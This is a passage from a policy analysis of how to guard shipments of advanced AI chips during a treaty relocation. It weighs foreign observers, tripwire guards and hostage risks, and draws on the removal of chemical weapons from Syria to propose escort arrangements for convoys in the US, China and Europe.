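Electronic tracking could raise q without putting an escort in the truck. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced chips are. An industry group called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since said it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify their chips' locations (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks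 on overseas AI chips* (2026)).

The bill would have little effect on r. Its text can't be read to require a kill switch or geofencing, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses. Chips in a truck have no power, so they can't respond to a location signal until someone plugs them in. During the journey, q still depends on seals, vehicle trackers, and people.

### More witnesses, more vetoes

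Suppose one observer has a 0.2 probability of staying silent about a theft because they were bribed, threatened or asleep. A second observer, from another organisation, has a 0.05 probability of staying silent. If their failures are independent, the probability that both stay silent is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so q, the probability that at least one reports the theft, is 0.99.

Independence is a strong assumption for two observers in the same car. A host commander who orders one of them out will probably order out the other, and a jammer that blocks one satellite phone blocks both. In the worst case, the second observer is silent only when the first one is too. The chance that both are silent is then 0.05, five times the first estimate, and the less reliable observer adds nothing. Observers who use different vehicles and communications, and report to different employers, come closer to being independent.

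The political scientist Scott Sagan has studied a similar problem at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards, as many American experts wanted after the attacks of September 2001, could make the sites less secure. Each new guard might be an insider who helps thieves, guards might work less hard because they expect others to do the job, and managers might take more risks because they feel safe.

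A larger crew is more likely to include an insider. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to help a thief, a crew of 12 has an 11 per cent chance of including at least one who is, and a crew of 24 has a 21 per cent chance. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a general security system as it gained guards and found support for two of the three ways Sagan says extra guards can reduce security, including the one in which a single fault defeats several safeguards. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that planners must think carefully about numbers, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. For chip convoys, a second independent observer is probably more useful than a tenth armed guard.

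Observers don't need the power to stop a shipment, and giving it to several of them would block many shipments even if each used it rarely. Suppose the United States, China, a transit state and a neutral sending state can each block a transfer, and each independently blocks 5 per cent of them. About 81 per cent of transfers (0.95⁴) would get through and about 19 per cent would be stopped, which is more than 220 out of 1,200 truckloads.

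If four parties each vetoed 5 per cent of shipments, the total blocked would be 5 per cent if they always objected to the same shipments and 20 per cent if their objections never overlapped. Retaliation could push the total much higher by raising each party's rate, as Russia's conduct in the grain inspections suggests. The draft by Scher and colleagues already includes two such vetoes, one American and one Chinese. Blocked shipments also have to wait in a depot, where each extra night gives an insider another chance to swap the chips.

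### Five escorts against four takers

The table below rates the risk that each taker ends up with the chips, assuming the escort travels without additional observers. It does not cover obstruction. Ratings marked "C" are based at least partly on a past case, and those marked "J" are based on judgment.

| Escort | Host government | Transit government | Escorts' own government | Armed gang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
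| Host state's own forces | High: it can order its guards to divert the load (C: Fallujah) | Medium: its police take over at the border, but it has less use for chips (J) | High: the host is their government (C: Fallujah) | Low: backup is close (J) |
| Mixed crews from rival states | Medium: the rival's guards would report a theft but couldn't stop it (C: Votkinsk) | Low: taking the load would anger two great powers (J) | Low: the rival's guards could hardly get the chips home (J) | Low: well armed, with local backup (J) |
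| Neutral state's personnel | Medium: they have no reason to hide a theft, but can't fight the host's army (C: Indian guards in Korea) | Medium: a small sending state has little leverage (J) | Low, if the chips never enter its territory (C: Iraqi aircraft in Iran) | Medium: they may leave when danger grows (C: Austrians on the Golan) |
| International agency's staff | Medium: credible witnesses, but the host can end their stay (C: UN guards in Iraq) | Medium: companies still own the cargo, so customs can detain it (J) | Low: any one government would control few of the crew (J) | Medium: lightly armed and far from help (C: UN guards in Iraq) |
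| Private contractors | High: police can order them off the truck (J) | Medium: it can arrest them, but has less use for chips (C: *Seaman Guard Ohio*) | Medium: it can plant guards and blame the company (J) | Medium: bribes are cheap beside the cargo (J) |

Eleven of the 20 ratings are based on judgment, and the other nine on cases that did not involve chips. The evidence is strongest for host governments, which have often moved dangerous goods past foreign inspectors or sent the inspectors home. It is weakest for armed gangs. The UN guards in Iraq faced gunmen and bombers who wanted to drive them out, so we can infer little from their experience about how robbers would treat a truck full of servers.

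The "medium" ratings for host governments average two different risks, because foreign guards raise q for secret diversion but not for open seizure, where q is already high. In the worked example, the guards would make a profitable secret diversion unprofitable, but a host that expected a penalty of only 50 could still openly seize the truck.

Other governments also have to believe the witness, and they would trust neutral or agency staff more readily than a rival's guards. Mixed crews might do better on L, because the government that lost the chips would hear about the loss from its own people and would be strong enough to act.

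### Would anyone dare to hurt foreign guards?

Supporters of foreign guards could object that the table undervalues these guards. To seize the truck, the host might have to injure or kill a foreign soldier, which the sending state could not easily ignore. In the model, the guards' presence would raise L.

Strategists call such a force a tripwire. It is too small to win a fight or even slow an attacker much, but the deaths of its members are supposed to bring a larger force into the war. The economist Thomas Schelling made the argument famous in 1966, when about 7,000 American troops in West Berlin faced a far larger Soviet army around the city. He wrote of the troops, "Bluntly, they can die," and argued that their deaths would force Washington to respond.

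Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that tripwire forces deter attacks. Deaths do not reliably lead to escalation. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 sailors, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Even an attacker who expects a response may strike anyway, hoping to finish quickly and make a counterattack not worth the losses.

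Berlin is weaker evidence than it looks. Reiter and Poast argue that the garrison had no attack to deter, because Soviet and East German archives contain no sign that Moscow planned to invade West Berlin. They think Korea is a better test. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South and told him that up to 20,000 American troops were there. Stalin refused, partly because of those troops. By September only 500 to 2,400 remained, according to North Korean estimates, and in April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion on the understanding that it would be over within days. Other things had also changed by then, and Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war.

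Surveys give the tripwire idea limited support. Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, told Americans about hypothetical attacks on US troops abroad. The attacks increased support for escalation "only modestly", and the desire for revenge explained the increase better than concern for the country's reputation. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues that governments want to stay free to avoid the wrong war, so they don't send small forces abroad to commit themselves to fighting.

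Other scholars are more favourable. Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, argues that nationalism can oblige a government to respond when its soldiers are attacked, so a small force can deter under some conditions. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, found that American allies were safer when a larger share of US military capability was on their own territory, and less safe when more of it was merely nearby. That favours having people physically present, but the study covers large deployments by a superpower to protect an ally, whereas a chip escort would be a dozen people inside the country they were guarding against.

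Reiter and Poast accept that larger deployments can deter by changing the local balance of power, but no escort could do that against the American or Chinese army. Police can also easily avoid the tripwire effect on a motorway by blocking the road, showing a court order and waiting. The guards may not lawfully shoot to keep the cargo. If nobody gets hurt, the sending state has a grievance over property, as Singapore had over its Terrex vehicles.

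Suppose a seizure has a 10 per cent chance of killing a guard, and the sending state would then retaliate with probability 0.3, imposing a penalty of 300 on the host. The guards add 0.1 × 0.3 × 300 = 9 to the expected penalty. For the government that expected a penalty of 50, this raises L to 59, still well below the gain of 80. Chinese guards in Ohio would add more than Nepalese guards because China could retaliate harder, but they would also make a shooting more dangerous for everyone.

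### Guards as hostages

Foreign guards can also lower L if the taker captures them and their governments become afraid to act. Bosnian Serb forces did this to the United Nations in 1995, under an arrangement similar to chip consolidation. A February 1994 agreement had removed heavy weapons from the area around Sarajevo or placed them at collection points, where UN personnel monitored them. During the first year, Bosnian Serb forces occasionally took weapons out. The UN usually got them back by negotiating and needed air power only once.

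The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how the system collapsed that May. Bosnian Serb forces removed more weapons, and the UN demanded them back by noon on 25 May. When the deadline passed, aircraft bombed an ammunition dump near Pale that afternoon and the next morning. The Serbs surrounded collection points, seized UN military observers and used some as human shields. By 30 May they had detained 199 UN personnel and were blocking access to another 224. The UN put further military action under review and lost control of the weapons wherever the Serbs had removed its staff.

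UN commanders had known their people were exposed, but they could not withdraw them all before the bombing, partly because they needed someone at the collection points to check that the weapons came back. Chip observers would have the same problem, because whoever seized the chips could also reach the people sent to verify their return. Bosnian Serb forces had already taken about 150 UN soldiers hostage around Goražde in April 1994, when NATO bombed them there. In documents published by the National Security Archive, the UN commander in Bosnia, General Rupert Smith, warned that the Serbs took hostages partly to prevent air strikes.

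The number of UN staff in detention worldwide rose from 52 to 118 in the year to March (Global Issues, *UN chief calls for immediate release of 118 detained UN staff*, 2026). The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, are holding around 70 UN personnel and have held some of them for years (Xinhua, *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen*, 2026). A second UN staff member has died in their custody, and in November the UN was still asking for access to the others (Xinhua, *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis*, 2026).

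The American and Chinese governments have more to lose than Bosnian Serb militias or the Houthis, but either could detain a crew without openly taking hostages, by opening an espionage investigation and refusing to let the crew leave. If that cut the expected penalty for an open seizure from 200 to 70, the seizure would become worthwhile, because the gain is still 80.

Mixed crews would have the same reciprocal protection as the missile inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah, as long as both countries were moving chips. Reiter mentions that Greek cities used the same idea during the Peloponnesian War, when they exchanged hostages to make their promises more believable. But a small neutral state that supplied escorts would hold nobody in return. An agency could keep its crews small and fly them out if relations between Washington and Beijing deteriorated, although that would remove the witnesses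 when q mattered most.

### Where the model fails

Nobody outside the taker's government knows v. If its leaders believe that extra chips could decide a race to build superhuman AI, they might value the load at 300. The expected gain would then be 240, which exceeds a penalty of 200 even if detection is certain. No escort can deter such a government just by watching it. Outsiders may also misjudge L, which depends on how angry other governments will be and whether they will accept what sanctions cost their own economies.

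The model also considers only one truck at a time, so it overstates the protection escorts provide. In the earlier example, about 25 loaded trucks are on the road at once in one country. A government that seized them all would expect to gain 25 × 80 = 2,000, but the penalty would still be 200 if the world's response were the same as for one truck. Unless the penalty grows with the theft, a government willing to accept punishment would therefore gain most by seizing as much as it can on the same day. The parties could limit the damage by having fewer loads on the road at once, but that would lengthen the programme.

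The formula treats q and r as separate, but nobody can recover chips they don't know are missing. If the 20 per cent chance of recovery applies only when someone notices the theft, the expected gain at q = 0.3 rises from 80 to 94, and the break-even q rises from 0.4 to about 0.45. If the theft is discovered only after the taker has used the chips, r is zero and the break-even q is 0.5. A monthly inventory could reveal who stole the example truckload, but too late to prevent a prohibited training run.

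Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, similarly criticizes the American bill, which lists "periodic" site audits as one way to comply. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The bill would also give the government up to a year to start requiring any checks. These delays are tolerable for an anti-smuggling law but far too long for a 120-day relocation.

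Deterrence is weakest against a government that is already leaving the treaty, because most of L consists of things it has decided to give up, such as its seat in the agreement and its reputation for keeping it. Scher and Thiergart similarly think it would be hard to make shared export controls on chips robust to a country that later decides to break them. If L falls to 60, the departing government gains from an open seizure unless r is above 0.4.

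The seizure would at least warn everyone, as the Acheson-Lilienthal board hoped a seizure of its atomic plants would. To prevent it, the parties would have to change r, for example by removing the chips in small loads early in the 12-month notice period, or by disabling them before they leave the building.

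## How can the roles be divided between several kinds of escort?

Each kind of escort is weak against a different thief, so the parties could split the work among several of them. Governments did this in 2013 and 2014 to get chemical weapons out of Syria during its civil war. Syrian forces moved the chemicals to the coast, and international inspectors checked them at the port. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships then took them away, and warships from five countries, some of them rivals, protected the cargo ships.

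### How the chemicals left Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States and France were preparing to bomb Syria when the Americans and Russians agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons by mid-2014. The Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September in Resolution 2118. The OPCW and the UN then formed a Joint Mission, led by the Dutch diplomat Sigrid Kaag, to oversee the work.

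Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, kept at 12 storage sites. It said it could not destroy them at home in time, so most had to leave by sea. OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) required the most dangerous chemicals, mustard agent and the main ingredients of nerve agents, to be out by 31 December 2013, and nearly everything else by 5 February 2014.

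Syria packed the chemicals and drove them to the port of Latakia, using equipment from other governments. According to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (2013), the United States provided nearly 3,000 container drums and a set of GPS locators, Russia provided armoured trucks, and China provided surveillance cameras and ten ambulances. Rappler reported that Syria also asked for armoured four-by-fours and electronic countermeasures, but Western governments refused because its army could use them against rebels.

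At Latakia, Joint Mission staff verified the chemicals before loading. Inspectors screened a random selection with portable spectrometers and left full laboratory analysis until the cargo was out of the country (Trapp 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). Inspectors also sealed the containers and took inventory again where the ships unloaded (OPCW, *Removal and Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons*).

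The Danish *Ark Futura* and the Norwegian *Taiko* then carried the containers out to sea. Two groups of ships with separate commanders escorted them (Danish Defence, 2014). A Danish commodore led the Danish, Norwegian and British ships, and Russia led the Russian and Chinese ships. The Chinese frigate *Yancheng* entered Syrian waters on 7 January for the first load, according to *Chinese frigate starts escort mission for chemical weapons* (2014). The British arrived a week later and joined the escort only in international waters.

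About 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals went to the Italian port of Gioia Tauro and from there onto an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, where specialists finished neutralising them at sea on 18 August. Plants in Finland, Britain and the United States were due to take another 650 tonnes or so.

### Six months behind schedule

The first load was only nine containers, and it left a week after the deadline for removing all the most dangerous chemicals. The Syrian authorities said there were two attempted attacks on convoys on 27 January, the day of the second load, but gave no locations, according to China Daily's *Syria reports 2 attempts on chemical convoy* (2014). Syria had a motive to stress the danger, since it was still asking for military equipment. Robert Mikulak, the American ambassador to the OPCW, said its requests showed a "bargaining mentality".

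IOL's *Chemical weapons convoys targeted* reports that the fighting did, however, keep inspectors from checking some chemicals before they were moved that day. The Joint Mission therefore had to rely on its check at Latakia to confirm what the chemicals were.

In February Syria proposed to finish removing the chemicals by the end of May. OPCW planners replied that 31 March was possible, and Syria then offered 13 April. By 27 March about half the chemicals were out. Fighting stopped the convoys again until 4 April, but by 25 April Syria had made 18 deliveries and 92 per cent of the chemicals had left. The rest were at one site that the army could not reach by road, so in May the government flew in packing materials.

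The *Taiko* stopped waiting for the last load and sailed in early June. The *Ark Futura* took on that load, about 100 tonnes, on 23 June 2014, after the twentieth delivery to Latakia. The two ships had loaded 182 containers in all, and the Arms Control Association notes that they finished nearly six months late.

These delays were expensive for the countries that had sent ships. *Workshop on the Lessons Learned from the International Maritime Operation* (2015), a report by UN and OPCW officials, describes costs far above the original estimates and governments seeking new funding and domestic approval. A small country that volunteers escorts for a 120-day chip relocation should budget for much longer.

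### Who had custody, and who could shoot

Syria remained the legal owner of the chemicals until they were destroyed. The OPCW's council decided that Syria lost possession and control when the chemicals left its territory, but the director-general told the council that Syria was responsible only until they were aboard the ships. Chemicals on a ship at the quay were therefore no longer Syria's responsibility, though they were still in Syrian waters. This discrepancy caused no known trouble, but with a $45 million load of chips, a similar one could affect who pays for a loss. An agreement should therefore name one moment for the handover and require a signature.

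| Leg | Custody | Armed protection | Independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage site to Latakia | Syria | Syrian forces, under Syrian law | Inspectors at the site, when they could reach it |
| Quay at Latakia | Syria, until loading | Syrian forces; Russia also offered port security | Joint Mission staff |
| Syrian territorial sea | Danish or Norwegian cargo ship | Danish, Norwegian, Russian and Chinese warships, with Syria's consent | Seals and loading records |
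| High seas | Danish or Norwegian cargo ship | The same navies, plus the British | Seals, then a new inventory at the next port |

The inspectors had no power to use force. Denmark's parliament voted to send 19 special forces soldiers as bodyguards for Kaag, according to Fox News' *Danish lawmakers approves sending ships to transport Syria's chemical weapons*. Resolution 2118 allowed states to transport the chemicals but set no rules for opening fire. Without a joint command, each navy presumably followed its own rules. Syria, the UN and the OPCW settled the legal status of the foreign forces in letters two days before the first load.

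The separate commands probably helped the operation survive Russia's seizure of Crimea in March 2014. NATO cancelled a joint mission it had been planning with Russia to escort the *Cape Ray*, and Italy and Germany escorted the ship instead. Off Syria, the Danish and Russian groups did not take orders from each other, and the removal continued.

But the looser arrangement also caused confusion about who would coordinate the sea operation. The countries with ships expected the Joint Mission to do it, while the Mission thought it was the countries' job. No government was willing to accept unlimited liability for an accident.

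### What the escorts could not see

Trapp concluded that no declared chemicals had gone missing, based on records that had to agree: those from the first inspections, the movement reports, the loading papers at Latakia and the unloading papers abroad. Soon after the removal, some of the towns that had held the chemicals fell to the Islamic State group, according to UNOPS, the UN agency that handled some of the logistics.

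The escorts could protect only what Syria had declared. *The Last of Assad's Known Chemical Weapons Are Now Out of Syria* (Barnes, 2014) reported suspicions of a secret arsenal the day after the last load sailed. Three weeks later, Syria admitted to having a plant for making the poison ricin. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed around 100 people. The United States and others blamed the Syrian government, which denied it.

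Since 2014 the OPCW has never been able to confirm that the Assad government's declaration of its chemical weapons was complete, a UN official explains in Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*, even though its inspectors had the right to visit any site in the country from September 2013. That right became much more useful after the government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2025), a decision about destroying whatever remains of the programme, credits the new authorities with "unfettered access to sites and personnel".

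The same limit applies to chips. If a government leaves 50,000 chips off its register, they will never be in an escorted shipment, and every escort in the country could have a perfect record while the missing chips go unnoticed. Finding those chips is a job for inspectors and intelligence services.

### Libya's precursors

The removal of chemicals from Libya in 2016 was smaller and quicker. The country had about 500 tonnes of chemical ingredients left from Muammar Gaddafi's weapons programme, and its government wanted them gone before Islamic State fighters could reach them. Libyans brought the chemicals to the port of Misrata, and a Danish ship took them to Germany for destruction that summer. According to Danish Defence, a Danish commander led this operation too.

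Libya's chemicals left in one voyage, without months of waiting, and Libya had asked for the help. A host's willingness may matter more than the quality of the escorts. The two cases can't settle this, because Libya also had fewer chemicals to collect.

### How chips differ from chemicals

Chips are easier to move than the Syrian chemicals in one respect, because they aren't poisonous. Some of the Syrian containers leaked, and Norwegian crews had to sail back to deal with them. A rack of chips can travel in an ordinary lorry and pass through almost any port.

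The chips are also far more tempting to steal than Syria's chemicals were. Nobody wanted to buy the chemicals legally, and other governments had to pay to get rid of them. By September 2015 the main fund for destroying them had received just over €50 million, not much more than one truckload of chips is worth.

The scale is different too. Syria's chemicals came from 12 sites and left through one port, at an average of about one container a day between January and June. In the earlier example, one country has to move 1,200 truckloads in 120 days, or ten a day, from hundreds or thousands of owners. Inspectors could not check everything at a single quay.

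Syria was also a weak state that faced the threat of American bombing and depended on Russia, which had helped write the plan. No outside power could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China, and foreign warships could not escort a convoy through Ohio or Sichuan.

Finally, the owners want their chips back in use, because each day in a warehouse costs them money. This gives them a reason to cooperate. But it also means that the chips have to stay under watch for as long as they work, whereas Syria's chemicals stopped being a risk once they were destroyed in a furnace or aboard the *Cape Ray*.

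### Three chip movements

The table below illustrates one way to divide the work for three shipments, each the size of the eight-rack truckload. The countries in the last column are only examples.

| Role | Inside the United States | Inside China | From Serbia to Norway through Montenegro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armed guard | US marshals | People's Armed Police | Serbian police, then Montenegrin police, then Norwegian sailors |
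| Observers | A Chinese officer and a CTB inspector | An American officer and a CTB inspector | Two CTB inspectors from different countries |
| Carrier | A private haulier that the CTB chooses | A state-owned haulier pulling a CTB trailer | Local hauliers, then a chartered Norwegian ship |
| Seals and records | The CTB inspector | The CTB inspector | The senior CTB inspector |
| Who may halt the move | The senior marshal, for up to six hours | The police commander, for up to six hours | The CTB's officer at the port, for up to 48 hours; at sea, the captain |

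#### Ohio to Virginia

The first truck leaves a data centre in Ohio for a monitored site in Virginia, a day's drive away. Congress has made the agreement's transfer rules enforceable in American courts, so US marshals can guard the truck.

The marshals work for the government best placed to steal the chips, and Beijing would object to that. But another armed crew could not stop that government from taking them, because American forces would outnumber any such crew on an American road. The marshals therefore protect the shipment from criminals while observers watch the marshals.

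Members of Congress would call the Chinese officer a spy, and the officer would surely report home on everything in view, so the arrangement should limit what the officer can see. Workers bring the racks to an empty loading bay, where the officer and the CTB inspector check the serial numbers and watch the doors close. Neither goes further into the building. On the road they ride in separate cars with separate satellite phones.

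The CTB chooses the haulier because the chips' owner might pick a company that would help it cheat. The driver is still the cheapest person to bribe, but a dishonest driver can't do much in sight of two observers and a car full of marshals. The CTB can also assign drivers on the morning of the trip.

A corrupt inspector could seal a rack of dead chips and record them as working. The Chinese officer therefore adds a second seal, and both governments receive the serial numbers and photographs before the truck leaves. Technicians test every rack before packing and again on arrival. If a chip works in Ohio but not in Virginia, the parties know to investigate the period between the two tests, though the chip may simply have broken on the way.

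Only the senior marshal may halt the truck, so a dishonest marshal could invent a breakdown. Giving the Chinese officer the same power would be worse, because China's government could then strand any shipment. If a halt lasts six hours, the truck goes to an approved holding site, and the observers stay with it.

#### Sichuan to Guizhou

Neither government would accept worse terms than the other, so the Chinese convoy matches the American one as closely as possible. The truck leaves Sichuan for a monitored site in neighbouring Guizhou province.

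The guards on a Chinese truck answer to Xi Jinping, and American critics would say that he could keep the truck whenever he liked. The best protection is to move chips in both countries at proportional rates, so that both programmes end in the same week. If the United States has 1,200 loads and China has 400, three American trucks leave for every Chinese one. If a Chinese truck disappears, Washington can stop the American ones that day. The drawback is that an honest delay in one country also holds up the other.

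China might arrest the American officer for espionage. If everyone on an agreed list had immunity, as at Votkinsk, China could not lawfully prosecute the officer, and it could reject names beforehand. China could still expel someone mid-journey, so the United States should keep replacements in China, and the truck should wait until one arrives.

Beijing would probably accept only a state-owned haulier for this work, but then one government would control the driver, the guards and the road. The CTB can reduce that control by supplying a locked trailer with its own tracker and cameras, so that the haulier provides only the tractor unit and the driver. Chinese security officials would suspect hidden microphones. To check for them, they could take apart a few trailers chosen at random from each delivery and use the rest.

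Seals are a weaker safeguard against a state than against a gang, since a government laboratory can probably copy most of them if it has enough time. A one-day drive with observers watching the trailer gives it little time to do so. An overnight stop is more dangerous, so the CTB should plan routes that finish the same day where possible. When a stop is unavoidable, the observers should sleep in shifts.

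The police commander may also get an order from Beijing that contradicts the agreement, and no clause can prevent that. The six-hour limit at least settles when a late truck counts as a violation, so Washington doesn't have to spend days arguing about it.

#### Serbia to Norway

The third shipment goes from Serbia to Norway. Serbia has no coast, so the truck drives to the Montenegrin port of Bar, and a ship carries the racks the rest of the way.

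Three sets of guards mean two handovers, and chips could disappear at either one. A single foreign crew would avoid the handovers, but it would need consent to carry weapons in both Serbia and Montenegro, and would have no police powers in either. It is simpler to change the guards but keep the same observers. Two inspectors stay with the racks from the data centre in Serbia to the one in Norway, and check the seals at each handover.

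Washington and Beijing may say that they trust only their own people, but that should matter less here because neither is the host or owns the chips. Both can also watch the camera feed and see the inspectors' names in advance.

For the sea leg, the CTB charters a whole ship under the Norwegian flag and sends it directly to Norway, to avoid a port stop like the one where Singapore lost its Terrex vehicles for two months. Chartering a ship is too expensive for eight racks. Twenty loads from the region could share it, though that would put $900 million of chips on one ship. A cargo worth that much would justify a warship escort, as in Syria.

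Montenegrin customs officers would reasonably object to letting a sealed container through their port unopened, since it could contain anything. They could X-ray it and, if they were still suspicious, open it, as long as both inspectors were present to count the racks and reseal the doors.

The CTB's officer at Bar may refuse to release the load only if a seal is broken, the count is wrong or there is a danger to life. If nobody can fix the problem within 48 hours, the racks go back to Serbia. The weakness is that Montenegro's harbour master can hold the ship for as long as the government wants, whatever the CTB's officer says. Montenegro has no stake in the chips, so the parties should pay it a fee for each load that leaves on time.
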